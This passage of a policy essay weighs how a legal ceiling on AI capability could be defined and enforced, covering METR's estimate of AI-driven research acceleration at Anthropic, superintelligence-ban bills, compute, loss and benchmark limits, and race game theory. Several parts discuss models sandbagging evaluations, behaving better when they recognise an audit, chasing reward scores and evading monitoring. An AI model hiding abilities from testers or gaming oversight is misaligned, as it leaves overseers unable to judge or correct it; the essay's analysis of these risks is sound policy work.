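| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The figure of 1.4 fits METR's conclusion least well. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent improvement. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 is too low. METR mentions both possibilities.

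The measurements also cover mainly tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. Messier work is also where AI might have a natural ceiling, and the measurements don't rule one out.

Studying only the models on sale would have shown a smaller change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included more of Anthropic's internal models. A feedback loop could therefore be well under way inside a company before the public saw any sign of it.

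#### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Earlier evidence also points to other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are a new method rather than a product of automated research.

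METR also found no bottleneck, such as computing power or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it is the best evidence yet against the objection about experiments and chips. But METR understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

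#### What Anthropic removed

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of the bottlenecks, the two points that matter most to the argument about feedback.

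Anthropic's explanation is believable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that they relied on hidden evidence. It also admits that much of that evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and its staff disagreed about some of it. METR doesn't seem to have gone looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The estimate of roughly double is the best available, but it is an informed judgement that outsiders can't check.

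### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic has also published several figures, which are more vivid than METR's but generally weaker evidence of how fast research is moving. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

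Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March. The median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, which Anthropic thought was a little high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

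By autumn, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reaches a similar figure another way. Ability depends on both training compute and methods, so if the pace of progress has doubled without compute growing any faster, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. And because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the increase in labour must now be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

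The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because one comes from a survey of the kind METR distrusts and the other from a chain of rough assumptions. The reasoning is still sound in one important respect, since a doubling of overall progress does imply a much larger gain in what each researcher can do. But AI also has to make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at its new speed.

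#### What the company told the public

Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

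Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly the cause. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore matters under the policy, though it is trivial as a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

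Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company regularly report how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures would be more useful than counts of code. The first would show how close a company is to full automation, and the third would show how much of its computing power goes into making better models.

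#### How soon research could run itself

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (May 2026) estimated a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz and Cotra both say that naively extrapolating from METR's findings gives a much earlier date, within about a year.

The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that each gain in ability brings a further gain in speed at least as large, which is what the dispute over r is about. One year in which progress doubled can't settle that dispute. Chips were also multiplying that year, so it didn't test what happens when hardware stays fixed. It does show that partial automation can have a large effect on the pace of research before AI reaches human level at research as a whole.

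### What a ceiling would have to restrict

Any ceiling would need a limit on new models. The limit would stop companies from scaling up, and it could also catch a model that passed human level through better methods, provided somebody tested it. On its own, though, it would let companies run as many copies of permitted models as they could afford and use them to look for ways around the limit.

Restricting AI's use in AI research would deal with the feedback loop, but it would slow progress without stopping it. On METR's estimates, AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If progress now runs at twice its old speed, taking AI out would leave

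2 − 0.8 = 1.2

times the old speed. Human researchers working at roughly that pace got from GPT-4 to models close to human level in a few years, so they could presumably go further. A ban on AI's use in research would therefore have to come with a limit on models, or it would only postpone superintelligence. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a restriction of this sort, for two weeks at a time.

Such a ban would also be hard to define. Nearly all AI research involves programming, and programming is one of the main things people buy AI for. A government could reasonably forbid companies from letting AI design and train new models without human direction. It would be much harder to forbid an engineer from using an assistant that everyone else may use, and the gains Anthropic reports come largely from engineers using AI in this way.

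Limits on the number of copies would sacrifice the most benefit, because many human-level workers are a large part of what people hope to get from stopping at human level. These limits also need to be the most selective, because a hundred thousand copies working together on one objective might be a superintelligence in a worrying sense, while the same number answering separate customers' questions are not. A sensible limit would leave ordinary use alone and restrict how much AI work one organisation can direct at a single goal, with the strictest rules for goals such as hacking and AI research.

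So a lasting ceiling would have to cover all three, though not equally. If r is well below 1, limits on models might hold for years even if some companies secretly automated their research, because each gain would be harder to find than the last. If r is above 1, one hidden group of AI researchers with enough chips could undo the arrangement within a year or two. Nobody knows which is true, so anyone who wants AI to stay at human level has good reason to restrict automated AI research before AI reaches that level, even if doing so delays the human-level AI they want.

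## Where the line could be drawn and measured

To restrict models, automated research or the number of copies, a government would need definitions that officials could apply. In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain proposed bans on superintelligence. The American proposal shows how hard such a ban is to draft, because whether it also forbids AGI depends on a single verb.

### The American and British bills

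Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

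The department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

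Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people shouldn't play such games. A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking personally, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

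The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Republicans control Congress, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the law firm Pinsent Masons doubts it will gain traction. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and in early December Sanders was still urging Congress to ban superintelligence.

#### "Match" or "exceed"

The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call both report the definition as AI that "exceeds" human cognition. Sanders's own office has also used that version, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

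The summary probably reflects the sponsors' intent better than the other versions, because it gives the full definition while they are one-line descriptions. Under the summary's wording, the bill bans AGI. But a court would go by the text of the act, and if that said only "exceed", a company could build AI as capable as people, but not more capable.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right and the law used the word "match", the new department might have to supervise the destruction of a product that people were already using.

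The definition also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This is sensible because developers keep improving models after training them, but the summary doesn't define "easily". A second part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It is close to the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, and nobody could safely test whether an AI meets either one.

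Casar also highlighted a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw existing AI is most convincing here, because models have been able to deceive people for years. The drafters could fix this by specifying how much deception or assistance is too much, but someone would then have to measure how much each system is capable of.

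*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the British bill as part of the same movement. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries too. The British and American campaigns justify a ban differently. One British supporter called superintelligence a threat to national security that a truly sovereign country could not allow, whereas Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, talks about stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Neither justification would help a court recognise a superintelligence, so a British ban would need a workable definition as much as an American one.

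An earlier American bill, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, avoids some of this by starting with tests. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days, and would fine developers who refused to take part at least $1 million a day. One purpose, according to the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress data for deciding what to regulate. The bill defines an advanced system by how its developer trained it, which is much easier to check than whether it surpasses humanity.

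### Training compute

Several American laws already use training compute as their dividing line. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the line at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above the line have extra safety duties.

Using training compute to set the limit has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, and very large runs take place in data centres that are hard to hide. A model also can't distort the figure by behaving differently when tested.

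But compute measures what goes into a model, and the same amount buys more ability every year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would in four years take

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

A few months later, it would fall below the level above which MIRI would ban training altogether. After about eight and a half years, it would take less than 10²² operations, an amount MIRI would let anyone use without permission. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, it would reach the first level after two years and the second after four. A law could lower its limit on a schedule, but nobody knows the right schedule in advance, and the limit would eventually cover computers that ordinary companies and universities own.

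A threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses models it was meant to cover. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less. Some of these were the most capable models in the world when they came out. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, lowering the limit tenfold makes up for about two years of progress.

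Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it puts no limit on the speed of its own research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but a limit on each run would miss most of this compute.

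Even within a single run, it is unclear what to count. In Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, the example is a model called Beam, whose developer pretrained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 similar chips for four more. Reinforcement learning therefore took at least

10,500 ÷ (10,500 + 6,144) ≈ 63%

of the chip time. Much of that went on having the model attempt tasks, which looks more like using a model than training one. A law that counted only pretraining would miss more than half of the work, and one that counted every attempt would need records of what each chip was doing.

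A compute limit also gives companies a reason to find ways to train with less compute, and each one they find weakens the limit. A method that lets a large laboratory stay under 10²⁶ operations may also let a small one build a system it could never have afforded.

#### Capping research instead of training runs

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, including who ran it and on which model and data, and publish how their total compute is divided among uses. In their illustration, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. Under the limit, it uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers.

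They concede that the basic scheme wouldn't withstand companies trying to cheat, but they think further auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% might really be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that leaves room for safety work and for serving customers, rather than the simplest one, which would cover everything an AI company does. In doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than let real capabilities research through. They largely ignore activities that need little compute. Ignoring these seems reasonable for slowing AI down, but it is riskier for holding AI at a fixed level, because a small experiment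 can occasionally lead to a much better method.

A limit like this would slow progress and could give officials time to notice that AI was approaching a ceiling, but the ceiling would have to be defined separately.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is closer to ability than compute is, because it improves when methods do. It measures how surprised a model is by text it hasn't seen before. At each point the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For n tokens,

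loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, which means it was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

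#### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this measure to coordinate limits across the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training one very good compressor of data. Compression and prediction amount to the same task, because a program that can predict a text only needs to store the parts it gets wrong.

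Pachocki suggested that companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Companies can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, it has no top score that models soon reach, and an unusual fall might be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

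Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of their training. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

That window may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the top of the window in

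(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months, and to the bottom of it in four. At the old rate this would have taken roughly one and a half to two and a half years. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

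Deciding where to set the limit is harder, because it isn't obvious what a model with a loss of 0.70 can do. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the window. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, which seems true. Companies would choose a number mainly because it was a little lower than the losses they had already reached.

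Loss per token is also awkward to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 125 tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, and the one that divides it into 160 has a loss per token of about 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

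The measure also has a more basic limitation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity than a less accurate one if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy. The effect is probably small across a large collection of text, but a legal limit might depend on differences of a few hundredths.

#### Kaplan's objections

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic published its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

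The most serious is that pretraining loss doesn't register anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares it with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
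| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. A ceiling is meant to limit the most a model can do.

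Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could skip part of this step and make up for it with reinforcement learning. They could also train partly towards a different objective, or let the format of their training data become less like the test's. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so nobody outside the company would notice. By contrast, a company could only look worse on a broad set of capability tests by selling a worse product or lying.

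Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that a company could trivially sabotage its own score if it wanted to. Loss might therefore be a useful measure among honest companies, but it would be a poor basis for a law that some companies wanted to evade.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning magnifies mistakes in the rewards, and a careless reward in just one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to chase scores. Larger pretrained models also seem to learn more general lessons from alignment training. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79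 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

Those four models are weak evidence. The total difference is about 16%, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Lower loss also carries a danger. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

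All three objections are strongest against a limit on pretraining loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that research people still oversee. As in Amodei's proposals, independent evaluators would check the figures, including those for unreleased models, and companies would observe a waiting period.

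Kaplan gives no number for any of these measures at which development should stop. The combination would be harder to game than a single score, because a company would have to manipulate all of the measures. But if loss crossed its limit and the capability score didn't, somebody would have to decide which one counted. A law could avoid that argument by requiring development to stop when any of them reaches its limit.

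### Capability tests

The most direct way to limit ability is to test it. Epoch AI's index, the most obvious candidate for a general limit, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. A model that does well on difficult benchmarks gets a high score even if it never took the easy ones, so researchers can compare models from different years that have few tests in common.

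The index has no mark for human level, however. A model that scores 180 does better across these benchmarks than one that scores 170, but the scores don't show whether either model matches a person. A regulator could test people on the same benchmarks, but would first have to choose between average adults and the best specialist in each subject, and the two choices would produce very different limits.

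A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores on Epoch AI's index but were 17 points apart when Epoch tested them on its own staff's work. A general limit would treat them alike. It could also allow a model that was dangerously good at hacking but mediocre at most other things, since the weak results would lower its score.

Anthropic's version of the index would be even harder for outsiders to use. According to *Epoch AI*, a profile of the research group, the company added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also ran its Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. That is reasonable for a blog post, but a legal limit would need one standard procedure and tests that no company controls.

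#### Tests wear out

Benchmarks stop being useful once models approach the top score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

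This problem is worse for a ceiling than for ordinary research. To enforce a limit, officials need tests that can distinguish models at the limit from models above it, so they have to write questions harder than anything the permitted models can do. The abilities that matter most for a ceiling are those in AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these are already getting harder to measure as they grow.

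Marking the answers also becomes a problem above human level. Unless a computer can check them, the examiners would need to recognise work better than their own, so tests could detect superhuman mathematics much more reliably than superhuman judgement.

#### Models that do worse than they could

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The model may fail because the examiners asked in the wrong way or gave it too little time. Its developer may have trained it to do badly on that kind of question, or may have made little effort to get a good result. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise the test and hold back, for instance because it learned during training that high scores lead to restrictions.

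Under a ceiling, a developer would want its model to fail the test, and perhaps the model would want to fail too, whereas people taking ordinary exams want to pass. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which would make such failures harder to interpret.

Examiners can check for hidden abilities by training the model further on the task and seeing whether its score jumps, which would suggest that the ability was there all along. They can also look for suspicious patterns, such as solving hard problems but failing easy ones, and compare the model's results with what its pretraining loss would predict. Loss makes a poor limit, but it would be useful here because a model with very low loss and modest scores should prompt an inspector to investigate further. None of these checks is conclusive, so it makes sense for the law to put the burden of proof on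 the developer.

#### Abilities that arrive later

A model can also become more capable after it has passed its tests. Its owner can give it better tools, let it think for longer, connect it with copies of itself or put it through more reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models in Kaplan's figures gained more than 10 points with no change in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

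Regulators could require a new test after every substantial change, at least for models that stay on a company's own computers. They would have only one chance to require a test of an open-weight model, before its release, because anyone could modify it afterward. Any limit on such models would have to account for the largest gain in capability that later training could produce.

### Limits on particular dangers

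*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI is too vague an idea to base policy on, because AI gets better at different things at different times. Instead of a general threshold, it recommends that governments watch for specific abilities that would threaten security, such as expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully automated AI research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

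With this approach, an official only has to decide whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, not whether it is "generally" as capable as a person. Experts who can judge that already exist, and their answer leads to a specific precaution, such as removing the ability or restricting who may use it. The approach also wouldn't restrict AI in medicine and mathematics, so society would give up fewer of the benefits.

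Setting a separate limit for each capability suits uneven progress much better than a single line does. If models become dangerous at hacking two years before they can plan a research project, the limit on hacking takes effect two years before the limit on research planning. The "precursor characteristics" in the Sanders and Casar bill follow a similar idea, although "deceive humans" needs a much higher threshold than the wording suggests.

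But a list only covers dangers somebody has thought of. Pachocki warns that companies may not be testing today for the abilities that appear next, and a superintelligence would probably be dangerous in ways nobody has listed. Useful and harmful abilities also overlap. A model that finds security flaws so that their owners can fix them has most of the abilities required to exploit them, so a strict limit on hacking would also weaken defence.

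Automated AI research deserves the strictest limit because it can produce all the other abilities, but it is also among the hardest to define. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is numerical, yet people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. A legal limit could avoid some of this disagreement by restricting what companies let AI do, for example by requiring people to approve the design of every new model. Inspectors can check who approved a design more easily than they can calculate how fast research would have gone without AI.

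### How low an enforceable line would have to be

A ban on superintelligence alone would be very hard to enforce, because the first convincing evidence of a violation might be the superintelligence itself. An enforceable line has to stop a company earlier, based on facts that inspectors can establish.

Compute is the best of these measures for deciding whom to inspect. If officials set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations or less and cut it by about two thirds each year, it would cover every likely candidate for some time. Inspecting some harmless models as well would do little harm. The decision to forbid a model should depend on what the model can do. A workable law would probably combine a limit on general capability with lower limits on AI research, hacking and biological weapons, and would stop development at whichever limit a model reached first.

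Inspectors would have to see models that companies haven't released. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best public model, scored 179.4. Inspectors would also have to be able to report their findings, which METR could only partly do after its assessment of Anthropic. A government could protect trade secrets and still enforce a limit if inspectors gave it their full findings in private.

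The limit would then need a margin for everything the tests miss, and Kaplan's figures give a rough idea of how large. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining, so a model that inspectors approved at an early stage could easily gain as much again. Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or about 42 points a year. At that rate, 22 points is about six months' progress, so the line should be at least that far below whatever it is meant to prevent. If AI research doubled its speed again, the same 22 points would take only about three months.

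That is a minimum, and it allows only for gains from further training. Large groups of copies and abilities that a model had concealed could add more. Nobody knows where superintelligence would fall on the index, so officials can't find the right limit by subtracting 22 from a known figure. They could set it only where tests still work and experts can still judge most of the answers, which for now means not far above the best models of late 2026.

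Such a line would be close to human level, so people who want AGI without superintelligence could reasonably support it. They would have to accept that it might stop AI before it became the independent, expert worker many of them hope for, because a law that took effect only once that system existed would leave very little margin before superintelligence.

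## Whether states and companies would keep to a ceiling

A limit near human level would forbid the product that AI companies most want to build, and some governments would think about building it in secret. Whether they tried would depend on what they expected to gain, how likely others were to catch them, and whether anyone could still stop them once they were caught.

### What a government would gain by cheating

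Suppose keeping to the ceiling is worth 60 to a state, building superintelligence first is worth 100, and a disaster costs 1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives fit together. If p is the chance of disaster, breaking the ceiling pays only when

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000 > 60, so p < 40 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 3.6%.

Disagreement about the danger can be enough to undo an agreement. A government that puts the risk at 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use, values cheating at −10 and so has good reason to keep its word. A government that puts the risk at 1% values cheating at 89, and would break the treaty even if it wanted the same things as the first government and had signed in good faith.

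Governments can also change their minds about the risk after signing. If safety research convinced one government but not its rival that the risk had fallen from 10% to 3%, the research would make the ceiling less stable. This is a good reason to agree in advance on what evidence would justify lifting the ceiling.

A threshold of 3.6% is about 12,000 times the highest risk that the physicist Arthur Compton considered acceptable for the first nuclear test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Compton set his limit at three in a million. They suggest that states might accept a far higher risk than Compton's limit if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

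Companies have weaker reasons for restraint, because their owners bear only part of the harm from a disaster. If a company counted that harm as 300 instead of 1,000, it would cheat at any risk below 10%. But governments can fine companies and imprison their executives, so whether companies keep to a ceiling depends mostly on whether their own governments want one.

### When a rival has already cheated

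The choice changes if a state believes that its rival is already building superintelligence. Suppose the rival's project carries a 10% risk of disaster and finishing second is worth 20. A state that stays out can expect

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82.

If it joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first, so success is worth 60 on average. But both sides now hurry, which raises the risk to q. Joining pays when

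(1 − q) × 60 − q × 1,000 > −82, so q < 13.4%.

So a government that would never cheat first at a risk of 10% would still join a race that raised the risk to 13%. Both sides would prefer that nobody raced, but each needs to be confident that the other won't, and a false rumour could be enough to start a race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how careless the teams in such a race would become. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

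Consider a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

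Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when success depends more on skill than on cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does letting teams know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to take risks.

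The model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it leaves out the option that matters most for a ceiling, which is that nobody does. Its high risk figures also assume teams that hate losing about as much as they fear disaster. On the payoffs used earlier, where disaster costs 1,000 and finishing second is worth 20, enmity is only about 0.07. With μ at 1, two teams would take full precautions if they knew neither their own skill nor their rival's, and the risk would be about 7% if they knew both. Leaders who really believe that superintelligence could kill them are much safer competitors than leaders who mainly fear defeat.

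Inspections keep everyone calm while a ceiling holds, because they show that rivals are complying. But if the ceiling fails, knowing exactly how far a rival has got could make the race worse. Foreign inspectors should therefore report whether a site is within the limits, and reveal as little as possible about how good its models are.

### Detection, punishment and time

Now suppose that other states have a chance d of catching the cheat before it finishes, and that sanctions leave it with 20 instead of 60. Cheating pays when

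(1 − d) × (100 − 1,100p) + d × 20 > 60.

| Chance of disaster, as the cheat sees it | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 2% | 31% |
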